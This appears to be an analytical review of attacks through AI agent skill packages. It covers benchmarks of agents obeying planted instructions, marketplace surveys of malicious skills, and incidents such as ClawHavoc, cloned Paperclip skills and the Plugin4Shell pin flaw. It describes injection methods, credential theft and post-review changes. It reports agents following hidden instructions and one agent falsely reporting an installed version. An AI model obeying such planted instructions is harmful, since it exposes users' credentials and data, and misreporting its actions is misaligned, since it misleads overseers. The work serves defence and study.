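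The researchers then gave the models the same altered skills with a policy authorising the planted action. A judge that could apply the policy should have recommended nearly all of them. Opus 4.5 recommended 1.5%, and Sonnet 4.5 recommended none. GPT-5.2-Codex and Haiku 4.5 also rejected about 90% or more. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended the most, at 67.6%, but it had also been the most lenient towards altered skills with no policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at distinguishing the two situations, recommending 10.3% of the altered skills without a policy and 63.2% with one.

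In the backup example, Opus 4.5 rejected the skill partly because the policy named the same server as the planted instruction. It treated the match as a sign of an attack, although the match was what made the upload legitimate. Its reasoning has some basis, since an attacker who could alter the system prompt might add the server to the policy, and a model restricted to yes or no can't check with the administrator. But such a screener would reject many of a company's own skills if the company had unusual legitimate procedures. Dedicated scanners use more than one model's opinion, but they face the same difficulty whenever the answer depends on information outside the package.

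### Tests on newer models

The *Skill-Inject* scores come from models that their makers have since replaced, running in products whose permission rules have also changed. Later tests exposed newer models to planted instructions, but none directly repeats *Skill-Inject*.

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) paired 48 of the *Skill-Inject* instructions with tasks to make 139 test environments. With no added defence, the attack succeeded in 52.5% of the environments against DeepSeek V4 Flash and 12.2% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Nemotron also completed fewer of the users' tasks (72%, compared with 88% for DeepSeek), so part of its apparent resistance may come from being worse at following skills in general.

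Fujinuma and colleagues also retested Sonnet 4.5, and the attack succeeded in 50 environments (36.0%). The *Skill-Inject* figures for that model changed between versions of the paper, so the gap from the 51.8% in the table above doesn't show that the agent had improved. Adding a general security policy with 48 rules cut the number to 37 (26.6%). Replacing the policy with a warning that named the exact action planted in the skill, which no real defender could write in advance, cut it only to 32 (23.0%). Having a second model clean each skill before the agent read it worked better, with attack success rates of 7.2% and 12.9% in two versions of this defence. This suggests that agents are bad at disregarding a harmful instruction once they have read it.

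*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test. Its 155 cases place harmful material in a skill's text and in the files around it, such as helper scripts, saved memories and reference collections. Each case has a program that checks the files and logs for specific traces of the unsafe behaviour, so the score doesn't depend on a model's overall impression. Two language models reviewed the cases and agreed, on average 91.3% of the time, that the program was checking for the attack described, so perhaps one case in eleven has a questionable test.

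The results depended on the agent's software as well as its model:

| Agent software | Model | Attack success (%) | User's task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 40.0 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5 | 37.4 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2 | 20.6 |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5 | 17.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4 | 39.4 |
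| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7 | 31.0 |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3 | 36.1 |

GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was vulnerable in half the cases under Codex and in a third under Claude Code. MiniMax-M2.7 scored almost the same under both. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's score in one product will hold in another. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack rate and the second-highest rate of completed tasks, so the table also gives little evidence that safer agents are less useful.

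Jin and colleagues found that agents were most easily misled by false context, such as poisoned examples or summaries. These attacks succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, while attacks that redirected the software the agent was running succeeded 19.2% of the time. This suggests that agents resist strange programs much better than documents that misstate the facts.

The attacks also disrupted the users' work. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50.0% of the original tasks and 31.7% of the altered ones. But some attacks succeeded in runs where the agent completed the whole task, so no failure would have prompted the user to look more closely.

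*SkillHarm*, a benchmark from June 2026, found that many apparent attack failures occurred because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file. These failures don't show that the agent would resist the attack, since it may open the same file during a different task. To reduce this problem, *SkillHarm* planted attacks only in files that agents had used in at least 30% of ordinary runs. This tests resistance better, but it also limits the attacks to files that agents are likely to use.

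### Low injection rates elsewhere

Developers now publish much lower success rates for prompt injection in general. One example is Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model). On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. For other companies' models, the chance with fifteen attempts was 9.2% for the strongest and between 24% and 53% for most.

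Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It made 200 attempts on each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its detectors for injected instructions, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and at least once in 18 scenarios. Even without the detectors, it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only seven scenarios. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection published in October, likewise found that newer or more capable models are not consistently more robust. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of its cases, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

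The 0.1% figure does not measure the chance that Fable 5.1 would obey a malicious skill. Anthropic defines an injection as an instruction hidden in content that the agent processes during a task, such as an email. Its detectors inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, but such text is much weaker evidence of an attack in a skill, which normally contains instructions.

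There is some direct evidence that resistance to injection doesn't carry over from one setting to another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes models that resisted all 140 attempts with hand-written injections in a web browser but could fail when the instruction was in a coding skill. The skill test combined 54 versions of such a skill with an otherwise harmless request to save and publish recent code changes, and the attacks had high success rates against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The command line returned scripted replies, so the test recorded what the agents tried to do without putting a real system at risk.

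Fable 5.1 is newer than even the latest models in these skill tests, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and may well be more resistant to instructions planted in skill files. A developer could find out by adding such files to its system-card tests.

### From susceptibility to harm

An attack success rate measures how often an agent complies with an instruction planted in a package, given that the agent reaches it. Estimating the rate of harm would also require knowing how many packages contain such instructions, how often people install and use those packages, and how often a permission prompt, a sandbox or an attentive user stops the action.

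These unknowns can change the answer greatly. Suppose agents comply with planted instructions half the time. If one skill use in 100 involves a planted instruction, agents will comply in one use in 200, but if one in a million does, they will comply in one in two million. Every success rate in these experiments is compatible with either frequency of planted instructions. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* states that its results have no bearing on whether any real marketplace holds comparable skills.

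A benchmark score also doesn't set an upper or lower limit on what a real attacker would achieve. Jin and colleagues tested their attack designs on strong agents and would have revised any risk category in which none succeeded, so their cases include attacks they already knew could work. But the *Skill-Inject* researchers kept their planted instructions simple and expect that an attacker who tailored one to a particular task and agent could do much better.

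In the experiments, warnings made agents less likely to follow the planted instructions, but agents still often followed them, even when the warning named the exact attack. A company that installs unreviewed skills therefore shouldn't rely on a warning in the system prompt to protect it. This holds even if malicious skills are rare, because installing a single one is enough to expose the company to an attack.

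## Surveys of public skill marketplaces

Agents that obey planted instructions are a serious problem only if people install skills that contain them. Several research groups and security companies have downloaded published skills in bulk and counted the bad ones. The share they found ranges from more than one in four to about one in 600, mostly because they counted different things as bad.

### Fourteen risky patterns

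Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, carried out the first large survey. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 listings from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two marketplaces that index skills from public GitHub repositories. They removed duplicates, very short skills and those not in English. They also lost 7,353 listings whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132 skills. Malicious skills are probably more likely than others to disappear, so the missing repositories may have lowered the results.

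The researchers looked for 14 patterns drawn from a separate reading of 500 skills. One program searched each package for risky code and phrases, while a set of ready-made filters looked for problems such as injected instructions and exposed passwords. Together they flagged 12,847 skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each flagged package and judged the problem to be real in 8,126 of them, or 26.1% of all the skills surveyed.

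The table lists the patterns, with counts from a smaller set of 1,218 skills. That set deliberately includes extra examples of the rarer patterns, so the counts don't show how common each pattern is in marketplaces.

| Group | Pattern | Severity | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Telling the agent to ignore the user's or system's limits | High | 23 |
| Prompt injection | Hiding instructions in comments or markup | High | 31 |
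| Prompt injection | Telling the agent to send its context to an outsider | High | 18 |
| Prompt injection | Subtly steering the agent's decisions | Medium | 26 |
| Data exfiltration | Sending data to a fixed outside address | Medium | 89 |
| Data exfiltration | Collecting keys from environment variables | High | 127 |
| Data exfiltration | Searching folders for sensitive files | Medium | 68 |
| Data exfiltration | Scripts that send the conversation to an outside service | High | 28 |
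| Privilege escalation | Asking for more access than the stated function needs | Low | 94 |
| Privilege escalation | Running commands as administrator without a clear reason | Medium | 41 |
| Privilege escalation | Reading stored passwords, keys or tokens | High | 52 |
| Supply chain | Dependencies without a fixed version | Low | 156 |
| Supply chain | Downloading and running outside scripts | High | 67 |
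| Supply chain | Deliberately obscured code | High | 55 |

The most common pattern is the unpinned dependency, which is usually due to carelessness. Of the 31,132 skills, 12.8% had only low-severity patterns, 8.1% had medium-severity patterns but no high-severity ones, and 5.2% (1,619 skills) had at least one high-severity pattern.

Liu and colleagues write that the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but some of their own examples don't. Their example of downloading outside scripts is a real skill that gives installation commands for Google's cloud tools and for a program that runs GitHub workflows. Their example of reading stored credentials is code that looks up the user's saved tokens for Google services, which a skill that works with a Google account would need. Both practices carry risks, but honest developers use them too. The researchers also assigned each pattern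 a severity before looking at any skills, so a package's purpose could not change its rating.

The security company ESET describes a similar case, a skill that promises to score videos using Google's Gemini, which requires reading an API key from the user's machine. ESET calls this access benign but warns that the author could later change the skill to steal the key. Anyone counting unsafe skills has to decide whether to include those that are benign now but could become harmful after an update.

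The researchers manually reviewed the 87 riskiest skills and found clear signs of malice in 23, such as deceptive names or data sent to an attacker's domain. Those 23 make up 0.07% of all the skills surveyed. This share is a minimum, because the researchers do not report manually reviewing the other 1,532 high-severity skills.

They also describe running 25 high-severity skills in isolated containers, although they say in their ethics statement that they ran no potentially malicious skills. In 18 of the 25, they recorded the behaviour they had predicted, such as reading credentials or contacting a suspect domain, and call this confirmed malicious behaviour. But the video-scoring skill would also read a key and contact an outside server, so a test like this is better evidence of what a package can do than of what its author intended.

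The count of patterns itself is fairly reliable. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, and measured against their labels the system had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. It also correctly passed 94.2% of the clean skills, a figure called specificity. These figures make it possible to correct the observed rate for the system's errors:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1) = (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.265

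The missed skills and the false alarms nearly cancel out, and the researchers estimate that the true rate is between 23% and 30%. The people who labelled the skills looked for the same 14 patterns, so this is the share of skills that contain those patterns, not the share that are malicious.

Other results also suggest that carelessness is widespread. Nearly 64% of the skill authors in the scan had published at least one flagged skill. The system flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, but when the researchers read 60 of the flagged ones, they judged 68.3% to be legitimate tools.

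### From 98,380 skills to 157 confirmed cases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, tried to separate malice from carelessness. The team, which overlaps with the first one, returned to the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and collected 98,380 skills. It again used 14 patterns but replaced some of them. For example, it dropped unpinned dependencies and reassigned their code, SC1, to command injection, so comparing the two papers by code gives the wrong frequencies.

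The researchers searched for these patterns, using GPT-5.2 to read the instructions in each SKILL.md, and flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4% of the total. They then ran each flagged skill, usually several times, in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys. They started it in the ways its documentation described and with inputs that GPT-5.2 had written. Each run was limited to 60 seconds, while monitoring software recorded network traffic, file access and system calls.

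A suspect skill went on to human review if it sent out a fake credential, made unexpected connections, unpacked hidden code or tried to gain administrator rights, and 762 skills did at least one of these. Two researchers separately read the logs and code for all 762, and they counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the original collection.

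Liu and colleagues list the software in their sandbox containers, including Python and Node.js, but mention no AI agent. A script can run without an agent, but an instruction in SKILL.md has no effect until an agent reads it. Yet the researchers describe 16 of the 157 skills as working entirely through instructions to the agent. They may have used an agent without saying so, or judged these skills by reading the text themselves. If no agent was present, the sandbox probably missed many skills whose only harmful content was prose.

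The researchers measured their reported precision of 99.6% on a test that left out the ambiguous skills that make classification difficult. The 150 malicious skills came from the 157 that the same procedure had already confirmed, and the 150 benign ones came from skills that had matched no pattern. In the 12 cases where the two reviewers disagreed about whether a skill was benign, they replaced it with another.

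The marketplaces eventually removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation. They are some evidence, but a marketplace has little reason to keep a free listing after a detailed security report, even if it isn't sure the report is right.

### What the confirmed skills had in common

The researchers found 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 skills. The most common was downloading and running an outside script (159 cases), followed by manipulating the agent's behaviour (119) and collecting credentials from the environment (112). SKILL.md files contained 532 of the vulnerabilities (84.2%), and script files contained 8.5%.

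Although 84.2% of the vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md files, the researchers classed only 209 vulnerabilities (33.1%) as attacks through instructions to the agent. A SKILL.md can also contain an ordinary shell command that downloads malware. A scanner that opens only script files would miss most of the vulnerabilities, but one that also searches SKILL.md for dangerous commands could catch many of them without understanding the prose.

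One actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 imitated a different brand and installed software from a remote server. They all shared 26 identical lines, including assurances that the skill never transmits the user's credentials. The actor also accounts for 370 of the 632 vulnerabilities, so the overall percentages largely reflect that actor's template.

The finding about SKILL.md holds despite this problem. At least 162 of the other publishers' 262 vulnerabilities (62%) were in SKILL.md, a minimum that assumes all 370 of the actor's were there too.

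A second finding, that attackers fall into two kinds, is less certain. Liu and colleagues divide most of the malicious skills into "data thieves", which run remote scripts, and "agent hijackers", which override the agent's instructions. They found only eight skills that did both, far fewer than expected by chance. But their statistical test treats the 157 skills as independent, and their figures imply that at least 75 of the 110 data thieves came from the one prolific actor. The apparent split may mostly reflect that actor's choice of method.

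The researchers confirmed 0.19% of the skills on skillsmp.com as malicious, compared with 0.08% of those on skills.rest. The difference is due to the actor's 85 imitations, all of which came from skillsmp.com. Without them, that marketplace's rate falls to 0.07%.

In 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%), both reviewers found behaviour that a reader could not have inferred from the public description. Nearly half of these behaviours involved contacting an undisclosed network address. Others included disguised code and actions that ran only under certain conditions. These are cases of capability overreach that were recorded or traced in the package. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparing documentation with behaviour is the best single way to detect malicious skills.

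The comparison would still have missed the other 42 skills. The researchers also don't report how often harmless skills behave in undocumented ways, so the number of false alarms the method would raise is unknown. They argue that honest developers have no reason to hide functions, but a developer can easily leave a server out of a short description without meaning to hide it.

At least one of the 157 may not have been a real attack. It was a copy of a presentation-editing skill with three added lines telling the agent to run a backup script that secretly uploaded the user's files. The skill, labeled "Full Upload Injected PPTX" in the paper, closely resembles the altered skill in the 2025 demonstration by Schmotz and colleagues. The two marketplaces index public GitHub repositories, so they could easily have picked up a researcher's example. Such a package is still dangerous to install, but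 it isn't evidence of criminal activity.

### Suspects whose triggers never fired

Of the 4,287 suspect skills, 4,130 remained unconfirmed. To estimate how many attacks they had missed, the researchers reviewed a random tenth of these, or 413 skills. They classed 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that needed more than one session to work. They write that the other 93.2% contained dormant triggers, code that would act only under conditions the 60-second test had not met, such as a certain date or a company's live server.

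Taken literally, this would greatly change the survey's main result. If 93.2% of the unconfirmed suspects were malware, about 3,850 more skills would be malicious. Adding the missed attacks and the 157 confirmed cases would bring the total to about 4,080 and raise the malicious share from 0.16% to 4.2%. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues call these skills "dormant malware", though they also call them potential threats.

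The researchers' other findings make the literal reading hard to accept. The unconfirmed suspects include 605 skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox but that the reviewers decided not to confirm. The researchers say most of these were harmless tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs, and a smaller group contained dormant or incomplete code. It would be odd if nearly all the suspects that did not behave suspiciously were malware when most of those that did were harmless.

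The figures are also hard to reconcile. A 4.9% share of the 4,130 would be about 200 legitimate tools, but a majority of the 605 is more than 300. Chance variation in the sample could only just account for the difference.

The three categories also don't include ordinary skills that matched a pattern by accident. There must have been some, because the researchers note that reading environment variables may be normal configuration. Many harmless programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions. A reviewer who finds such a condition in a suspect package knows that some code went untested in the sandbox, but still has to establish that this code is harmful.

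The 157 cases are best read as a minimum. Adding the 1.9% that reviewers identified as missed attacks gives about 235 malicious skills, or 0.24%. The researchers did not similarly check the 94,093 skills that had matched no pattern. *MalSkillBench* later included 703 malicious skills found in the wild, so there were more to find, though that collection isn't a random sample either.

### ClawHub and later counts

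ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw, was an easier target than a catalogue of GitHub repositories. According to the security company Snyk, in early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there by supplying a SKILL.md file, without a security review.

In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February 2026. Their scanner combines fixed rules with language models that judge each skill. It found at least one critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%) and an issue of another severity level in 1,467 (36.8%). The critical category covers prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Suspicious downloads were by far the most common, appearing in 10.9% of skills.

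The broad definition of a suspicious download includes files from unknown websites and GitHub releases by unfamiliar users, so an honest developer with few followers could trigger it. The researchers report no false alarms at the critical level among the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, but popular skills are the least likely to come from unfamiliar users. Even for popular skills, finding no false alarms in 100 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

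The researchers read flagged skills and confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9% of the total. They didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so this is also a minimum. They counted copies of a skill separately if the names or authors differed, and they identified at least one party that had generated more than 40 skills from one pattern. They report that their critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but this doesn't establish the scanner's recall, because they found those skills by checking what the scanner had flagged.

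Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports the largest count, in which ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. ESET flagged about 25,000 (2.8%) as suspicious and more than 3,000 (about 0.3%) as directly malicious. By then, the early surveys covered only a small part of the available skills. When Liu and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

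VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files for malware, uses a language model to read whole skills, including their scripts. In February, VirusTotal (2026) attributed 314 malicious skills to a single publisher, twice as many as the January survey of GitHub-based marketplaces had confirmed in total. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reported that the service had analysed 35,878 submitted skills. This figure counts every skill analysed, not only the malicious ones. Even the malicious share of these submissions would not give the rate for any marketplace, because submitted files may not resemble a marketplace's contents.

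### Why the rates differ

The table sets out the rates. The dates are those of data collection, except for ESET, where the date is that of its report.

| Survey | Skills | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 | Any of 14 patterns | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| | | A high-severity pattern | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| | | Clear signs of malice among 87 skills read by hand | 23 | 0.07% |
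| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 | A revised set of 14 patterns | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| | | Suspicious behaviour in a sandbox | 762 | 0.8% |
| | | Malice confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 | An issue of another severity level | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| | | A critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| | | Malice confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | about 900,000 | Suspicious | about 25,000 | 2.8% |
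| | | Directly malicious | over 3,000 | 0.3% |

The often-quoted rates of 26.1% and 0.16% differ by a factor of about 160. Different counting criteria could explain this gap without any change in the marketplaces between December and January or a serious error in either survey. Such criteria produce an even larger gap within the December survey's single set of packages, where the rate falls from 26.1% to 5.2% when the researchers exclude low- and medium-severity patterns, and to 0.07% when they count only skills in which they found clear signs of malice.

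Much of the difference between the 26.1% and 0.16% rates comes from different definitions of a bad package. A skill that installs the latest version of a harmless library counts toward the first rate but not the second. The first rate helps a marketplace estimate how many packages need better maintenance, while the second is more relevant to a user worried about theft.

Much of the remaining difference between the surveys' rates comes from how much evidence each survey required. Pattern matching counts a package for what it appears able to do, while the January survey required suspicious behaviour during a short test and agreement between two reviewers. Each added requirement removes false alarms but also excludes some real attacks. Pandey and colleagues got their 5.4% threat rate by reading files without running them, so it is more comparable to the 4.4% and 5.2% in the table than to the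 0.16%.

Evidence from outside a skill's folder can also change the verdict on it. In *Context matters* (2026), Holzbauer and colleagues studied 238,180 skills together with the repositories they came from. A command that downloads a program looks less alarming if the repository shows that the program is the project's own and has been maintained openly for years. The repository is only partial evidence, though, since an attacker can copy a legitimate project or take one over.

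Snyk's confirmed rate is about 12 times that of the January survey. Definitions can't fully explain the gap, since both teams were looking for deliberate malice. Snyk's methods may explain some of it, because Snyk did not require a skill to misbehave in a sandbox and counted copies separately. ClawHub was also under attack in early 2026, and a few prolific publishers can greatly change the rate of a small marketplace. If the 314 skills that VirusTotal traced to one publisher were all among Snyk's 3,984, that publisher alone would account for 7.9% of them.

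### How common planted instructions are

Planted instructions, the kind of attack used in the agent experiments, are much rarer than the overall rates suggest. The December survey found prompt injection in 209 skills (0.7%), and Snyk flagged it in 2.6% of skills on ClawHub. In the January survey, only 38 of the confirmed malicious skills (about 0.04% of the collection) overrode the agent's instructions or hid instructions from readers. This count excludes skills that manipulated the agent in subtler ways. All of these figures probably also miss contextual injections, which a survey can recognise as attacks only if something else in the package reveals them.

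The surveys also count packages, not installations, so a malicious skill that nobody installs raises the rate as much as one with thousands of users. The December survey describes a backup skill with 2,847 downloads that sent the user's credentials to an outside server. Download counts are a poor measure of exposure too, because publishers can inflate them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills reach high download counts before ClawHub removed them.

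## Reported incidents and field demonstrations

Reports of individual cases can sometimes show what happens once a package reaches the machines of people who install it, which surveys that count packages on a marketplace can't. In 2026 security companies publicised four such cases. Criminals were behind two of them, a malware campaign on ClawHub and a family of cloned skills on skills.sh. The other two were demonstrations by the security firm AIR, which planted a harmless skill of its own and later published a flaw in four coding agents.

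A well-documented case shows that an attack works against real marketplaces, but it can't show how common such attacks are, because companies publish only the cases they catch and consider worth publicising. The numbers in these reports are also easy to misread, because they count packages, installations or agents. None of the four cases includes a count of people who lost passwords or money.

### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

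In late January 2026, attackers signed up as developers on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and began uploading skills. Koi Security (2026), which sells tools for controlling the software that employees install, audited all 2,857 skills on the site around 1 February. It found 341 malicious ones and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

The skills were presented as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos, trading on prediction markets or keeping other software up to date. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional, but it included instructions to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can buy on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser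 data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. The Windows program could also record keystrokes.

In Koi Security's account, the user downloads and runs the malware by hand. Trend Micro, another security company, found that instructions in SKILL.md could lead the agent to present the fake requirement to the user as a normal part of setup, after which a password dialogue box appeared. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about how readily agents carry out harmful actions themselves, which is what the planted-instruction experiments measured. It mostly exploited people's trust in a package and in the agent that explained it. Permission prompts for the agent's actions would not have protected someone who ran the installer in a separate window.

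The six malicious skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Three included instructions for the user to install a fake authentication program. Two prediction-market skills performed real searches, but each search also gave the attacker control of the user's machine. The last, presented as a weather tool, read OpenClaw's configuration file and sent the contents to an outside address. This is a clear case of capability overreach, because a forecast doesn't require the agent's stored credentials.

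### Why the ClawHub counts differ

Reports on the campaign give totals of 341, 824 and 1,184 malicious skills. The figure of 1,184 is older than the figure of 824, so the three totals are not successive counts of a growing number. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, which draws on work by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the 1,184 figure to 5 February. OpenSourceMalware, a site that records malicious packages, made a separate early count.

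| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | 27–29 January | First group of uploads | 28 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 31 January–2 February | Second group of uploads | 386 |
| Koi Security | about 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
| VPNCentral | by 5 February | Packages from 12 publisher accounts | 1,184 |
| Koi Security | 16 February | Continued scanning as ClawHub passed 10,700 skills | 824 |

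The malicious share of ClawHub's skills fell from 11.9% to roughly 7.7% in the two weeks or so between Koi Security's two counts. The number of malicious skills rose about two and a half times, but the total number of skills nearly quadrupled. The second share is approximate because the 824 malicious skills counted may include some that ClawHub had already removed.

The figure of 1,184 probably reflects a different counting method, since growth can't explain it. Koi Security researcher Oren Yomtov checked each of the original 341 skills individually. The larger count groups packages by publisher, with 677 from a single account. It could include packages already gone from the site, several versions of one skill, or uploads that were harmless in themselves. Any of these could explain the gap, but the published figures don't show which one did. The safest figure to quote for the start of February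 is 341, because Koi Security listed every skill by name and anyone could check the list.

Other companies confirmed the campaign. OpenSourceMalware traced the skills it found to a control server whose address also appears in Koi Security's report, and Trend Micro analysed the malware itself. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes an imitation of ClawHub's tool that Snyk found separately. The Hacker News (2026) article reports Koi Security's audit, so it is not an independent count. A later review by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, also cites that audit, along with a Bitdefender report that about 17% of the early OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious.

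Nobody has published a count of infected machines. ClawHub removed the imitation tool on 3 February, but Snyk then found a variant under a slightly different name with nearly 100 installations. VPNCentral reports that many of the malicious skills stayed up after the removals began and had thousands of downloads. These installation and download counts are at best upper limits on the harm, since some people who installed a skill would have ignored the request to install something else.

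### A test skill whose linked page changed

AIR's first demonstration tested what happens when a skill stays the same but a page it links to changes. The firm published its account on 22 June 2026, and the software trainer Johannes Hoppe later checked it against the public record. According to Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026), the package promised to interview the user briefly about their brand and then design a landing page with Google's design tool Stitch. Its files contained no malicious code, but they referred the agent to Stitch setup documentation at an address that belonged to AIR, not Google.

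After the skill passed review, AIR changed the page's contents. An agent following the skill's setup steps would then receive AIR's new instructions, although nothing in the folder had changed. Li and colleagues had described this kind of attack in their threat analysis, and AIR's test is evidence that it works outside a laboratory.

AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The new instructions collected only the user's email address. The scanners AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and Nvidia, had all marked the skill as safe. To flag it, a scanner would have needed to check who owned the linked site or treat any skill that takes setup instructions from a website as a risk.

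Hoppe found the request to add the skill to a public GitHub repository, the review of that request, and the file itself, which was still online on 23 September. These confirm that the skill existed and that the repository accepted it, but not the figure of 26,000, which rests on AIR's own records. "Reached" is also vague. It could mean that an agent installed the skill, opened the page or sent back an address, and only the last would show that the agent had followed AIR's instructions. One person may also run several agents.

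Nothing was stolen in this case, but people unknowingly gave their email addresses to a security company. AIR's result shows how far a skill can spread with paid advertising, which a criminal could also buy, but it gives little indication of how far an unadvertised skill would spread. The file stayed online, so its safety still depends on who controls the linked site. If AIR let the site's address lapse, someone else could register it and write new instructions for every agent that still has the skill.

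### Clones that became malicious after six days

Within three weeks of AIR's report, a criminal was changing skills after publication to steal credentials from users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose developers publish skills for it. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, somebody using the name Karli created an imitation of the Paperclip project on GitHub on 2 July 2026 and copied all of its source code, including the skills.

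By 5 July, the copied skills were listed on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. They were still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installations. On 11 July, Karli added a setup guide to seven places in the repository, with instructions for agents to download and run a program from Karli's server. The listings kept their names and installation counts, and that day the skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's list of trending packages.

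The downloaded program looked for passwords and keys in 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine and 108 on a Windows one, then sent what it found to the same server. Zenity Labs ran the skills in isolation and recorded the program being delivered and collecting credentials. The firm's published observations of the server cover only 16 to 21 July, so it is unclear how long the server was distributing the program.

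By 2 August the installation counters for the family totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not the number of users and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Many individual skills had counts near 300,000, and Zenity Labs notes that several shared a repository and referred to one another. If people usually installed six of them together, 1.7 million would mean about 283,000 installations of the set. Even that figure could include repeat installations, installations by automated systems and deliberate inflation.

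Installing one of these skills did not steal anything by itself. The agent also had to open the setup guide, which it would normally do only when Paperclip was missing or not running, and then follow it. Zenity Labs advises companies to treat a machine as compromised if the program ran, and otherwise to treat the installation as an exposure to investigate. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that the installations are not unique users, but it contains no count of victims to support its title.

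Karli also published two Python packages containing much the same malware on PyPI, the main public site for Python libraries. Somebody spotted the first within two hours, and Amazon's security scanner and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported it. Mańkowski reported the second within an hour. These reports are independent evidence that Karli was distributing malware. The skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks after the change. PyPI's longer experience with malware may explain part of the difference, but the skills were also harder to recognise as malicious because they contained only directions for fetching the stealing program, while the Python packages contained the program itself.

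### Pinned versions that agents did not check

One remedy for changes after review is to pin a package to the reviewed version. In August 2026, Red Hat (2026) warned that updates to Claude Code plugins, installable bundles that can include skills, were not pinned to a version or checked for their contents. A user who reinstalled a plugin got the author's latest published version. Some marketplaces did pin their plugins, using a 40-character code that identifies an exact snapshot of the files.

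On 17 September AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell, which defeated those pins in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Agents can prevent this by comparing the installed files with the pin and stopping if they don't match. Li and colleagues had proposed storing a similar identifying code with each skill a user approves, which would fail in the same way if the agent never made the comparison.

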